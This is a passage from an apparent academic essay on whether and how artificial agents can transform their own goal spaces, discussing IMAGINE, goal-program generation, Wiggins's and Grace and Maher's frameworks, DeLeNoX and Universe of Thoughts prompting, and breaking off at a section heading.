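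The same procedure also leads to mistakes. An agent that has heard "grasp red lion" and "grasp red lamp" treats "lion" and "lamp" as equivalent, so it turns "grow red lion" into "grow red lamp", which is impossible. IMAGINE has no standard for rejecting such goals in advance. It draws from its known goals half the time and from its imagined goals the other half, and does not rank them by rarity or by changes in competence as some of the agents in section 1 do.

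By section 1's definition, an imagined sentence is a goal only if it comes with an achievement test. IMAGINE learns its test from the partner's descriptions. One neural network turns a sentence into a list of 100 numbers, and another uses the list to predict whether the sentence is true of the current scene. During training, the sentences the partner says count as true of the final scene, and all the other sentences the agent knows count as false. The trained test can also be applied to sentences the partner has never said, so the agent can practise an imagined goal and check for itself whether it has succeeded.

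For example, the partner tells the agent when it has grown an animal but never mentions growing a plant. When Colas and colleagues tested agents on growing plants before imagination began, the agents brought food and water equally often, as they would for an animal. Once the agents began to imagine and practise these goals, they gradually learned to bring more water, because their achievement test gave a positive result only when they had brought water.

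### What imagination added

Colas and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs. IMAGINE's success rate was 0.95 on the goals that the partner had described. On the held-back goals, the success rate was 0.76 for agents that imagined goals and 0.51 for agents that did not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

This gain depended on the agent's design. Its networks process each object separately and in the same way, so what the agent learns about handling one object carries over to others. When the researchers replaced the part that chooses actions with a network that took in the whole scene at once, the success rate fell to 0.15 with imagination and 0.17 without it, so the agent gained nothing from imagining suitable goals.

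The quality of the imagined goals also mattered. Colas and colleagues measured "precision", the share of imagined goals that the agent could achieve. Word substitution had a precision of 0.45, so more than half of the goals it produced were impossible or meaningless. Agents that used it still did about as well on the held-back goals as agents supplied with exactly those goals to imagine. When the researchers lowered the precision, the agents still explored more than agents without imagination, but they no longer did significantly better on the held-back goals. Random strings of familiar words did not help with those goals either.

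### New sentences from old words

Colas and colleagues describe the imagined goals as "out-of-distribution", meaning that they fall outside the range of examples the agent has learned from. This is true only of whole sentences, not of the individual words. The researchers chose held-back sentences whose words were as familiar as those in the partner's sentences but were combined as differently as possible. For example, an agent that imagines growing a plant has already heard "grow" in sentences about animals and "plant" in sentences about grasping.

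The researchers measured precision at the end of training, when the agent had discovered every goal that the partner could describe. The agent removes known goals from its imagined set, so the achievable goals left in that set must all have been among the sentences the researchers had already written and held back. About 45 per cent of the goals it was imagining by then were therefore on the researchers' list, and the rest could not be achieved.

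Impossible goals such as "grow red lamp" are useless combinational novelties rather than transformational ones, even though they break the researchers' grammar. In that grammar "grow" applies only to living things, yet the agent tried to grow furniture by bringing it supplies, which Colas and colleagues compare to a child trying to feed a doll. The grammar describes what is achievable in Playground, and the agent has no access to it. The agent's own rules are its stock of words, its procedure for swapping them and its achievement test, and these allow "grow red lamp" just as they allow "grow green tree".

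The swapping procedure replaces one word with another, so an imagined sentence always has the same number of words as the original. The agent can never join "grasp red cat" and "grow green tree" into a single goal, since this would require a longer sentence and a word such as "and". In a supplement to their paper, Colas and colleagues were able to list every goal the agent could imagine.

The achievement test also limits which goals the agent can have. It scores each object based on that object's features and the position of the agent's hand, and the goal counts as achieved if any object scores above 0.5. An agent with this test could not have the goal of putting the cat to the left of the sofa, because the test doesn't compare objects with each other. Colas and colleagues suggest adding relations between objects in future work. That would change the constraint rules (R), but the researchers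 would make the change rather than the agent.

### Learning the words

IMAGINE's goal space does change in one sense. Before the partner first uses the word "grow", the agent has no sentence about growing and no trained test for it. It can acquire both afterwards. As with the robot in section 2, an observer who starts with the untrained agent sees its goal space expand, while one who starts after the agent has learned all its words sees only recombination.

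However, the agent relies on its partner for this change, since the partner supplies each new word and indicates which scenes it applies to. Boden's caveat about adults who slip the key ideas into a conversation applies here, because the partner's job is to describe achievable goals.

In one experiment, Colas and colleagues gave agents the partner's descriptions only in the first tenth of the episodes. Agents with imagination still did better on the held-back goals than agents without imagination that had the partner throughout. So imagination can keep improving an agent's skills after the teaching stops. But the agent gets no new words after that point, so everything it imagines uses the vocabulary it already has.

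IMAGINE is now mainly of historical interest. Colas and colleagues avoided pretrained language models because they wanted to study how an agent could start exploring without prior knowledge of language. By 2023, Colas and other researchers were using such models to assist goal-setting agents. A separate line of work still used hand-written goal languages but made them much richer.

### Games written as programs

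Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, start from the observation that people invent far stranger goals than artificial agents do. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. Artificial agents' goals are mostly positions in space or short sentences like IMAGINE's. Davidson and colleagues wanted a language for writing down the goals people invent, and a program that could produce new goals in the same language.

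They first collected 98 example games. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom containing balls, blocks, a bin, furniture and other objects, and each invented a game to play there. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and include a scoring system.

The researchers then translated each game by hand into a program. Every program has a section of "preferences", which describe what the player tries to do, and a section of scoring rules. It may also describe how to prepare the room and when the game ends. For example, in one participant's game, the player scored a point each time they threw a ball against a wall and then caught or touched it. The program has to specify this sequence of events, and its scoring section counts how often the sequence occurs.

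An interpreter can run these programs on a record of someone's play and work out the score. In section 1's terms, a program is therefore both a goal's representation and its achievement test. The language can also express things that IMAGINE cannot, such as relations between objects, conditions that must hold over time and events that must happen in order.

People's games were partly repetitive and partly idiosyncratic. Davidson and colleagues broke the programs down into small structures, ignoring which objects they mentioned, and found 126 distinct structures. The five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences, while exactly half of the structures appeared only once. The researchers see this long tail as evidence of creativity. It is also a reason to be careful about the language, since a structure used by one person in 98 could easily have been missing from it if that person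 had not taken part.

### Searching the space of games

The Goal Program Generator needs a way to judge games and a way to find them. It judges them with a fitness function, which gives each game g a score for how human-like it is:

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

Here φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the program, and θ is a list of weights. The features include the program's size, whether it contains redundant expressions, how well its parts relate to each other, and whether any participant had ever done what it requires. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged versions of each human game by replacing part of its program with randomly generated code. They adjusted θ so that the real games scored higher than the damaged ones.

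To find games, the generator uses an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites, which looks for good solutions of many different kinds instead of a single best one. It keeps an archive divided into 2,000 niches and stores at most one game in each. A game's niche depends on how many of its preferences match each of nine typical activities (including several kinds of ball-throwing, stacking blocks and sorting objects), how many preferences it has altogether, and whether it requires any preparation. The search goes as follows:

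1. Generate some initial games at random from the grammar of the goal language and put the fittest in the archive.
2. Pick a game from the archive and alter it, for example by regrowing part of its program or exchanging parts with another game.
3. Work out the new game's fitness and its niche.
4. Keep the new game if its niche is empty or if it is fitter than the game already there.
5. Repeat from step 2.

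Davidson and colleagues keep two copies of the archive, one for games that pass a basic coherence check and one for games that fail it, and they report only games that pass. The search fills 95 per cent of the niches in less than a tenth of its running time. The 98 human games fall into only 47 niches, so the generator produces games in 1,953 niches that no participant's game had occupied.

Some of these games combine familiar activities in odd ways. In one, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball that lands in the bin, so a player who wanted a high score would not throw any. In another, the player earns 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs also in the bin.

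Many of these games are combinational novelties, since the generator exchanges parts between programs and can put throwing and stacking in the same game. The results got substantially worse when the researchers removed this exchange. All the games are also exploratory novelties, because the goal language allowed every one of them before the search began. The researchers had also set the boundaries of the 2,000 niches in advance. An "empty" niche is a part of the permitted space that participants had not reached, so filling it does not require a new rule.

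Unlike IMAGINE's imagined goals, the possible programs are infinite in number. The generator can rearrange the language's predicates, such as "on", "in" and "holds", but it cannot add new ones. An agent could therefore explore this space forever without transforming it.

The generator also does less than an autotelic agent, since it never plays the games it creates. Davidson and colleagues hope such programs will one day give artificial agents richer goals.

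### How people rated the games

A second group of 100 people rated 90 games without knowing where they came from. There were 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same niches ("matched" games) and 30 generated games from niches with no human game ("unmatched" games). Each person rated three games of each kind on seven five-point scales. The raters read plain-English descriptions, which the researchers had produced from the programs with the help of GPT-4.

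Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, give the average ratings. Four of the seven are most relevant here.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |

The main analysis, which adjusted for differences between individual raters and games, found no significant difference between human and matched games on any of the seven scales. In most pairs, the human game and the generated one called for largely different actions, so the matched games were not just copies. Raters found the unmatched games less human-like than both other kinds, as well as harder to understand and less fun to play.

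The analysis found no significant difference in creativity between any of the three groups, but they may still have differed. On the scale used in the analysis, the estimated gap between human and unmatched games was 0.489 with a standard error of 0.316, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.1. The estimated gap for fun was 1.02, which was significant. A simpler test on the raw ratings did find that people rated the human games slightly more creative than the unmatched ones. Agreement between raters was fairly low.

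People rated games with higher fitness as more understandable, fun to play and human-like, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues think this is because the fittest games are probably the most typical. This explanation fits their fitness function, whose most heavily weighted feature measures how closely a program's sequences of elements resemble those in human games. A search guided only by this function would favour games that people find less creative, although the archive partly counteracts this by requiring different kinds of game.

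Neither result is direct evidence for or against transformation. The raters judged how creatively designed a game was, and a clever game within the existing rules could score highly. The generator's evaluation rules (E) give higher scores to games that resemble those people had already made. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding other standards, such as novelty or learning progress, which might lead the search to different games but would not change the goal language.

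### Who changed the goal language

The rules of the goal language changed during the project, before the generator ran. Davidson and colleagues first tried to write the participants' games in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems to computers. Some games contained elements with no clear equivalent in PDDL, so the researchers moved away from it and developed their own language. They alternated between translating more games and updating the language's grammar to accommodate them.

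The robot in Section 2 needed a similar change before it could have the goal of keeping the ball moving. But the participants could already think of their games, so nothing suggests that their goal spaces changed. The researchers changed the formal language meant to describe the participants' goals, because they could see what it left out. The generator could not detect such a gap, because every game it could produce was already in the language.

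The researchers also had to write code to test the new terms. They did not write this code for a few rare terms, and 12 of the 249 components in the human games depend on conditions that the interpreter could not check. A program containing such a term is grammatical, but the part that uses the term has no working achievement test.

Davidson and colleagues left some games out of the dataset instead of changing the language. They omitted one participant's game that referred directly to the interface and its controls, and another participant's description of several games or levels at once, because both were too complex. They also excluded games that required too much subjective interpretation.

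In the interface game, the participant set a goal involving the equipment for controlling the simulation, not just the simulated room the researchers had in mind. The goal language mainly describes objects, places and what the player does with them, so including this game would probably have required different kinds of terms. This is only one case, and it does not show that the participant had changed any rule of their own. But the 98 games make human goals look tidier than they are, because the researchers left out some of the games that were hardest to fit into a fixed language.

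Davidson and colleagues expect that the language would also have to change to express goals in other settings, such as turning on the light in an unfamiliar holiday flat without bumping into anything. They are less sure how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school. In both cases, people would have to extend the language.

### A second language for a different game

Some of the same researchers soon had to adapt the language again for *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025). Davidson, Todd and colleagues built a two-dimensional game, rather like Angry Birds, in which the player launches a ball at a chosen power and angle. The levels contain bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. Participants invented 394 goals, such as landing the ball in a bin with bonus points for breaking boxes on the way. The instructions required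 goals to be measurable and reasonably achievable, which again excluded some kinds of goal.

The researchers simplified their earlier goal language and adapted it to the new game. People still came up with the goals, but this time a language model drafted each translation, and the researchers checked and corrected the drafts.

The game is simple enough to show how a goal can be new in one space and old in another. A player can choose from 100 power settings and 360 angles, which gives 36,000 possible shots. For each goal, the researchers could simulate every shot and record how many points it would earn. Any goal about a single shot in a given level therefore corresponds to a table of points for the 36,000 shots. The space of all such tables already contains every goal of this kind, but it is a theorist's space of the kind described in section 2. A goal language needs a term for portals to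 express the goal of sending the ball through one as anything other than a list of shots.

Davidson and colleagues worked on inferring a person's goal from their shots in this game, and did not build a new goal generator for it. Their method calculates how likely the person's shots would be under each goal in a list of candidates, then picks the goal that makes them most likely. Because it always picks from the list, it would attribute a listed goal even to a person who was pursuing an unlisted one.

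## How could an agent change the rules of its own goal space?

When the language for describing games turned out to be too narrow, Davidson and colleagues extended it themselves. To extend its own language without help, an agent would need something to prompt the change, a way to decide which rules to change, and a way to produce new ones. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that supply some or all of these. Nearly all concern ideas and artefacts, such as recipes or pictures of spaceships, so applying them to goals goes beyond what the researchers claimed.

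### When a search fails or breaks its own rules

Wiggins thought Boden had assumed that creative agents stay inside their conceptual space until they deliberately change it. Real agents sometimes find nothing worth having, which he calls uninspiration, and sometimes produce things that their own rules exclude, which he calls aberration. He suggested that an agent could use both to work out which of its rules to revise.

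| Condition | What has happened | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Generative uninspiration | The space contains valued concepts, but the traversal rules (T) reach none of them | Usually T, sometimes the constraint rules (R) |
| Conceptual uninspiration | The space contains no valued concepts | R, or the evaluation rules (E) |
| Hopeless uninspiration | E values nothing in the whole universe | Nothing the agent can revise, so the designer has to step in |
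| Perfect aberration | E values everything that T produces outside the space | R, to admit all of it |
| Productive aberration | E values some of what T produces outside the space | R, to admit the valued part, and T, to stop producing the rest |
| Pointless aberration | E values nothing that T produces outside the space | T |

The robot from section 2 can have six goals of the form "put X in Y", but its T reaches only the three that involve the box. Suppose its E assigns value only to goals that involve the drawer. The robot then has generative uninspiration, which changing T would fix. But to change T usefully, the robot needs an example of a valued goal, which it has not found. Wiggins sees no clear way to choose the example automatically, except at random or with an "oracle", which could be an exhaustive search of the space or a human user. Exhaustive search is easy for the robot's six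 goals but impossible for the infinitely many programs in Davidson and colleagues' goal language.

If the robot's E valued only goals about motion, the result would be conceptual uninspiration, because R allows no such goals. Changing T would not help, so the robot would have to change R or E. Wiggins leaves open how it should do so.

Aberration gives the agent more to work with, because it already has an example of what its rules leave out. If B is the set of things that T produces outside the space, and V is the part of B that E values, then

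B = (everything T can reach) \ C

V = the members of B that E values

Suppose the robot starts swapping nouns freely, so that an object can appear where a place should. It can now produce nine goals that R excludes, including "put the ball in the cup" and "put the book in the book". If E values only goals that are physically possible, V probably contains just one of them, the ball in the cup, which makes this a case of productive aberration. Wiggins would use the one valued goal as a positive example for retraining R and the other eight as negative examples for retraining both R and T.

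He considers aberration essential. He argues that an agent can transform its space only by first straying outside it, unless its rules change arbitrarily. An agent that never strays, he says, will eventually exhaust a finite space and stop developing.

Aberration can provide the wording of a new goal, but the agent may still have to build a test for whether the goal has been achieved. The robot can accept "put the ball in the cup" because its existing achievement test can check whether one thing is inside another. If T had instead produced "keep the ball moving", adding this phrase to R would not have enabled the robot to detect motion.

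The learning method that turns examples into new rules stays fixed, and Wiggins assumes that the agent has one. E usually stays fixed too, since he counts a change of rules as valuable if it lets in something already valuable under E. The exception is conceptual uninspiration, which a change to E could fix. He does not say how the agent should make such a change, and he leaves how discoveries could change E to future work.

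### Surprise as a trigger

In *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (2015), Grace and Maher extend Wiggins's framework so that surprise can trigger a change of rules. They were influenced by Suwa, Gero and Purcell's study of how architects sketch. The architects kept noticing unintended features in their own drawings. These discoveries often led them to reformulate the design task, which led to more discoveries.

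In Grace and Maher's model, R is a set of expectations that the agent learns from examples, including things that other agents have made. For each concept *a*, R gives a likelihood *l(a)* and a confidence *c(a)*, both between 0 and 1. An observation can then violate the agent's expectations in two ways:

- It is unexpected if *l(a)* is close to 0 and *c(a)* is close to 1, meaning that the agent was sure it would not see such a thing.
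- It is inexplicable if *l(a)* is close to 0 but *c(a)* is not close to 1, meaning that the agent knew too little to have a firm expectation.

The agent revises R in both cases, so that what it has seen no longer looks so unlikely. Grace and Maher regard the response to an inexplicable observation as ordinary learning. An unexpected observation can also make the agent look for more things of the same kind, which they call specific curiosity. The agent does this in four steps:

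1. Find the rules that led it to predict so confidently that *a* was unlikely. Call this set Rₐ.
2. Build a relevance function, r(x) = 1 − (the likelihood of x according to Rₐ alone).
3. Temporarily replace the part of T that looks for novelty in general with a rule that looks for things whose relevance is close to 1.
4. Update R in light of what it finds.

Grace and Maher illustrate the model with a hypothetical program that learns from an online recipe site and contributes recipes of its own. When the program first finds a slow-cooked dish, it assigns a very low probability to the eight-hour cooking time, but it has seen so few recipes that its confidence is also low, so it just learns that such dishes exist. Later, after reading many Western recipes, it confidently expects to find ginger in sweet baked goods, so a recipe for chicken with ginger and soy surprises it.

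Their third dish, chicken paprikash, shows what happens after a surprise. Their version combines a sauce thickened with a roux (flour cooked in fat) with spices such as cumin, paprika and chilli. The program predicts that roux-based sauces will contain herbs, stock or cheese, so it extracts the rules that made this combination seem unlikely and generates other recipes that break them. It might add chocolate to a roux-based sauce or bake a curry in a pie. The program can also surprise itself. By analogy with a calzone, it might spread tomato sauce over an omelette before folding it, then re-evaluate the result and find that it violates the program's expectations about omelettes.

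The relevance function can serve as an achievement test for goals. "Make a recipe that breaks the same expectations as chicken paprikash" is a goal in the sense of section 1, since the agent can represent it and measure how far a recipe achieves it. Nobody has to write this goal in advance, and the range of such goals grows as the agent learns. With three rules, the program could build a relevance function from any of seven non-empty sets of rules. With a fourth rule there would be fifteen sets, and the eight new ones would all include the fourth rule. A curiosity goal based on one of these eight would be transformational relative to the first three rules.

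The transformation would still be modest. The program describes recipes by their ingredients, steps, cooking times, tags and reviews, so it could become curious about how noisy a dish is to cook only if one of these recorded the noise. It always builds its relevance functions the same way and judges the results by users' ratings. Its curiosity about roux is temporary and serves a general search for novelty that its designers built in.

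### Relearning what counts as different

DeLeNoX, the spaceship program described in section 2, changes its rules on a schedule. It alternates between exploring with one measure of difference and learning a new measure from what it has found.

In the exploration phase, Liapis and colleagues use novelty search, an evolutionary method that favours designs for being unlike other designs. A small network draws each ship on a grid of 49 by 49 pixels. The ship must be in one piece and fill at least half the height and half the width of the grid. A valid ship's score is its average distance from its 20 nearest neighbours, which may be current ships or unusual ones that the search has stored:

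ρ(i) = (1/20) × Σ d(i, μₘ), for m = 1 to 20

Here μₘ is the m-th nearest neighbour of ship i, and d is the distance between two ships. The program runs this search 100 times, for 50 generations each, and keeps the ten highest-scoring ships from each run.

In the transformation phase, the program uses these 1,000 ships to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the picture from them. The list has only 64 numbers, so the network has to pick out patterns that recur in many ships. The program also blanks out random pixels during training, which forces the network to rely on broad patterns. These 64 numbers, or features, then define d for the next exploration phase. Two ships that looked similar under the old features may be far apart under the new ones, which sends the search in new directions.

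Liapis and colleagues tested what the retraining added by comparing six rounds of DeLeNoX with six rounds that used the initial features throughout. The first ships were mostly V-shaped, so the initial features mainly detected diagonal edges. After retraining, the features responded to round or vertical areas, and the ships developed curves and spikes. The ships stayed simpler without retraining, even though the networks that drew them grew in the same way.

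This is reasonable evidence that a fixed measure of difference can hold back a search, but it comes from only one series of rounds of each kind. Nobody rated the ships, and the researchers measured diversity with features that DeLeNoX itself had learned. The benefit may also have limits, since Liapis and colleagues suspect that after the third round the shapes became too complex for 64 features to capture.

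As section 2 explained, the retraining changes which ships the search is likely to find but not the constraints on valid ships. The same retraining would change R for an agent whose goals were written in terms of the features, such as "make feature 12 as high as possible". Each time the agent relearned its features, the vocabulary of its goals would change, and it could aim for roundness when before it could aim only for diagonal edges. DeLeNoX has no such goals, but its method shows how a vocabulary could come from an agent's own products rather than from a list written by engineers. The engineers would still fix the number of features, the training method, the timing and the instruction to look for difference.

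### Noticing that a search is stuck

An agent that changes its rules on a schedule may do so too early or too late. It could instead change them when Wiggins's conditions hold, but then it has to know when they do. His definition of generative uninspiration refers to everything the agent could ever reach, which no agent can check in the middle of a search.

Linkola, Guckelsberger and Kantosalo, in *Action Selection in the Creative Systems Framework* (2020), offer a version that an agent can check. Their framework mainly describes how an agent chooses its next action while exploring. It divides each step of the search into up to six operations: the agent observes its position, assesses it, filters out unsuitable actions, predicts what the remaining actions would lead to, chooses one and carries it out. A position consists of an idea and an artefact that expresses it, such as the idea of freedom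 and a picture of unlocked shackles. The agent assesses the value, validity and novelty of the idea, the artefact and the fit between them.

Because the agent assesses its positions as it goes, it can keep track of how badly the search is going. Linkola and colleagues give it a value threshold, ε, and a number of steps, m, for which it will tolerate poor results. The agent notices that it is uninspired at step k if

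every evaluation from step t to step k is below ε, where k ≥ t + m

With m set to 100, for example, the agent would notice after a long enough unbroken run of low scores. Linkola and colleagues also suggest that an agent could stop exploring when its scores pass a threshold, which it could adjust based on its own history, or when it predicts that further actions are unlikely to improve on what it has. They say that the elements of their framework could also drive transformations, but they do not describe how the agent would choose new rules.

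The framework thus provides a possible trigger for changing rules, but the trigger is hard to set correctly. Linkola and colleagues note that an agent may have to pass through a poor region to reach a good one. If m is too small, the agent will give up on rules that would have worked, and if m is too large, it will waste time on rules that won't.

The agent also cannot tell from a run of low scores which rules are at fault. The robot that values only drawer goals and the robot that values only goals about motion would get the same low scores from the three box goals, but the first needs a new T and the second needs a new R. They could find this out by checking every goal that R allows. An agent with an infinite goal space could not check them all, so it would have to try one kind of revision and see whether it helped.

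### Changes that leave the reward alone

Reinforcement-learning agents change themselves whenever they learn. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* considers which of these changes count as transformational. It assumes that the agent must make the change itself, so only changes to its policy for choosing actions can count, not changes to the states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities of their outcomes or the reward function.

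In its mapping based on transitions between states, which section 2 introduced, a transition belongs to the conceptual space if its probability exceeds a threshold, α:

P(transition) = P(the agent chooses the action) × P(the action has this outcome)

Suppose pulling the drawer's handle opens it 90 per cent of the time, but the robot pulls the handle only 5 per cent of the times it could. The transition to an open drawer then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. If α is 0.1, this transition is outside the space. If the robot learns to pull the handle half the time, the probability rises to 0.45 and the transition enters the space. The paper classes this as a transformation of the space, and as transformational creativity if the new transition is rewarding enough.

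By this standard, ordinary learning could transform an agent many times a day. These transformations would not change the reward function, so the agent would be finding new ways to pursue the same goal. The paper's account of transformation is therefore too broad for a theory of goals.

It also suggests a change to the state-based mapping that would bring it closer to goals. If the space consisted of the agent's own model of the world's states, the agent could change the space by revising that model. An agent can only have goals about states it can represent, so a revision that let it represent a new kind of state would make new goals possible.

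The paper also describes an earlier mapping by Colin and colleagues (2016), in which evaluation itself can change. The lower level of their agent searches for a good policy, while the upper level searches for a pair of functions, one that scores policies and one that improves them. Switching to a different pair can make the agent work on a different part of its task. However, the upper level evaluates each pair by how well it helps to solve the problem at hand. The agent can thus acquire a new standard for a sub-task but not a new final end, much like the agent in section 1 that looks for a key to get through a maze.

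*Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* likewise keeps the goal fixed, and failure triggers the search for a new means of reaching it. In its example, a robot has to leave a room with the lights off, but they stay off only while something holds down a switch. The robot knows how to push a box into an empty space but has no concept of pressing a switch, so it has to discover that it can push the box onto the switch. It thereby gains a concept that it could later use in other goals, such as keeping the switch pressed for its own sake. The search for a new means can therefore widen the range of possible goals, although the robot would also need some reason to adopt one of them.

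### New rules from other agents

In *Transformation Is All You Need* (2026), Luke and Cronin propose that agents could pass on new ways of thinking as well as the things they have made. People do this often. Luke and Cronin's examples are telling students to think of negotiation as problem solving and telling a golfer to hold the club as if it were a bird.

In their model, each agent searches a space of artefacts with a "topology", which gives the probability that the agent will discover any particular artefact next, based on those it already knows. When the agent finds that it is stuck, has exhausted the space or cannot make useful progress, it switches to searching for a better topology. It considers the topologies it has used before and how good and novel its discoveries were under each. It then adopts a new topology and goes back to making artefacts.

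An agent can also send its peers a topology that has worked well, and they may try it on similar problems. Agents can share "aesthetics" too, the information they use to judge value, so one agent can influence another's E. Most of the other mechanisms described so far leave E unchanged or change only how an agent measures novelty.

The proposal is a framework, and Luke and Cronin report no experiments with it. They leave open how an agent should score a topology and how it would construct a new one. They also admit that the approach may be of little use to computers, because human creativity may mainly be a way to get around biases and limited working memory, problems that may affect computers much less.

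Luke and Cronin don't use constraint rules. In their view, a ring of carbon atoms was always a valid idea for Kekulé, but so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. This may be true of Kekulé, who could certainly have understood a drawing of a ring. Their view doesn't work for the robot in section 2, because a new topology could make the robot more likely to think of the drawer but could not give it the term for motion that it lacks.

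Another agent might provide the missing part. A second robot that already had goals about motion could send the first one a term for motion and a program that tests for it. If the first robot's sensors recorded positions over time, its goal space would then expand. But the new goal would come from its peer, much as IMAGINE's words came from its social partner. Although the goal would be new to the first robot, the group would already have it, and some other mechanism would be needed to explain where the group first got it.

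### Rewriting the assumptions of a task

Most of these proposals require the agent to have some explicit description of its rules. Language models make this easier because they can write down a task's assumptions and then write different ones. *Universe of Thoughts* does this with a prompting method that has a version for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

It describes a task in terms of a problem P, requirements H that cannot change, and assumptions R that can. A solution belongs to the space if it addresses P and satisfies both H and R. The exploratory version keeps R fixed and looks for solutions close to those the model has already found. The transformational version, described in section 1, replaces R with new assumptions, R′, and then looks for a solution under them. It checks that R′ preserves the original task, and rejects any R′ that removes the task's main difficulty or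 does not allow a meaningfully different set of solutions.

The researchers tested the method on three problems of their own: controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge, designing an electricity tariff that reduces peak demand without cutting off critical uses, and increasing contact between social groups. Ten PhD students rated the answers, and the creativity score was the average of novelty and usefulness. Among the methods that used GPT-4o, the transformational version scored highest on the bridge problem (0.68, compared with 0.65 for the next best) and the electricity problem (0.62, compared with 0.56). On the social contact problem, it scored 0.55, slightly below the top score of 0.56.

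The results were weaker on HypoArena, a set of tasks that involve proposing scientific hypotheses. Using a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the researchers compared seven methods on 100 tasks. The exploratory version came first, winning 32.7 per cent of its comparisons, and the transformational version came sixth, with 17.3 per cent. An automated judge preferred the full method to a version without the rule-changing step in only 54.2 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

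The researchers traced part of the problem to the model's reasoning after a rule change. It sometimes found a promising new assumption but failed to work out its consequences in the final hypothesis. When the researchers made the model derive a consequence explicitly in selected cases of this kind, the average rank of its answers rose from 7 to 2.5. They suggest that changing rules works best when a task has few constraints and a clear objective. This fits their results, but they had only two tasks of that type, so the explanation is tentative.

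In this method, the model changes its assumptions because the researchers have chosen the transformational version, not because anything in the tasks triggers the change. It also changes only the means of reaching a goal. In the electricity task, it may drop an assumption about how tariffs work, but it still has to reduce peak demand.

Researchers could try to make the method change ends by moving "reduce peak demand" from H to R. The model could then replace this aim with another, such as making bills easier to understand, but the check that preserves the original task would reject the replacement. If the researchers removed the check, the model could write any number of new aims and would need another rule to choose among them.

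### Whether the designer is the source of every new goal

Each mechanism changes some rules by following others that it leaves unchanged. DeLeNoX relearns its features but never revises the way it learns them. Grace and Maher's program can build many different relevance functions, but always by the same procedure. A designer could add another level that revises these procedures, but that level would need its own rules. As explained in section 2, this regress has to stop at something the agent cannot rewrite.

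A critic can use this regress to argue that an artificial agent's goals are never really its own. On this view, the designer is the source of any new goal, because the designer wrote the fixed rule that changed the agent's rules and made the goal possible.

This conclusion depends on what "source" means. If it means only that the agent could not have reached the goal without the designer's work, the conclusion is true but weak. A child could not have formed most of its later ambitions without the people who taught it to speak, but we do not usually call those people the source of those ambitions.

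If "source" means that the designer determined which goal the agent would reach, the conclusion doesn't follow. A rule for revising rules takes the agent's history as an input, so it can lead to different results in agents with different histories. Suppose one copy of the recipe program learns from Western recipes and another learns from recipes in which ginger appears only in savoury dishes. Chicken with ginger and soy would surprise the first, and gingerbread would surprise the second, so they would become curious about different things and pursue different goals. A designer who did not know which recipes they would see could not predict those goals.

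The critic might reply that the designer and the environment then share the credit. This is fair when the environment supplies a nearly complete goal, as when one robot sends another a ready-made term and test. It is less convincing when the result depends on what the agent has already learned and made. The recipe program itself invented the omelette with tomato sauce, which counts as surprising only because of the expectations the program has formed.

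The reply to the critic works best when a new rule depends on what the agent has learned, as it does in Grace and Maher's model and in DeLeNoX. It is not enough for the goal to be one the designer could not have predicted. A robot that added places to its vocabulary by drawing words at random might end up with "put the cup in the sink", which no designer had chosen, but the robot's own experience would have contributed nothing to the choice.

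Even then, the fixed rule limits what the agent can arrive at, perhaps narrowly. If a robot can only add places from a list of ten, its designer has in effect written every goal it could gain. A robot that can write new achievement tests in a general-purpose programming language is limited mainly to goals its sensors can check. Wiggins raises a similar concern about how much of a program's behaviour its programmer put there directly and how much emerges when it runs. He warns that simply training T to match R might "coach" an agent too closely and restrict what it could create.

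DeLeNoX falls between these extremes. Liapis and colleagues chose the number of features and the method for learning them, but not what the features would detect, and they found many of the later features hard to identify even after training. They also set the program to search for ships that differ from one another, and retraining could not change that.

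## Why would an agent value a goal that its present standards do not recognise?

An agent that becomes able to represent a new goal still needs a reason to pursue it. Most of the mechanisms in section 4 do not change the evaluation rules (E), so the agent judges whatever it finds by the standards it already had. This usually works for ideas and artefacts, but less well for goals, because a final end is itself a standard.

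### How an old standard can favour a new rule

Kekulé's benzene ring, the example from section 2, shows why people can see the value of an idea that breaks their rules. As Boden notes, the ring opened up the whole field of aromatic chemistry, which chemists explored for many years. But they could tell that the ring was a good idea by a standard they already had. Wiggins points out that they judged a proposed structure by whether it explained the chemical data, whatever its shape. The ring broke the rule about chains, but it explained the data better than any chain did.

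Wiggins's test for a valuable change of rules, mentioned in section 4, follows the same pattern. If R and T become R′ and T′, the change is valuable when there is at least one new concept, c, such that

c is in ⟨⟨R′, T′, E⟩⟩ⁿ({⊤}) for some n, and ⟦E⟧ selects c

The agent can now reach something new that it values. R and T have changed, but E is the same.

He also argues that E must be independent of R. If an agent could value only what its constraint rules allowed, nothing outside the space could score well, and the agent would have no reason to expand the space. He therefore has E identify valuable properties anywhere in the universe of concepts. A standard such as "explains the data" can then apply to structures nobody has thought of yet.

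Boden reports an engineering example in which an artificial system acquired a new sense. Researchers at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillator circuits in real hardware, and were amazed to get a primitive radio receiver. The winning circuit picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. This depended on unforeseeable accidents, such as a soldering iron left plugged in. Boden uses the case against critics who say that artificial systems can never acquire fundamentally new capacities. However, the researchers were selecting circuits for how they oscillated, so sensing radio waves counted in the circuit's favour only because it contributed to the oscillation.

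### When the new thing is a standard

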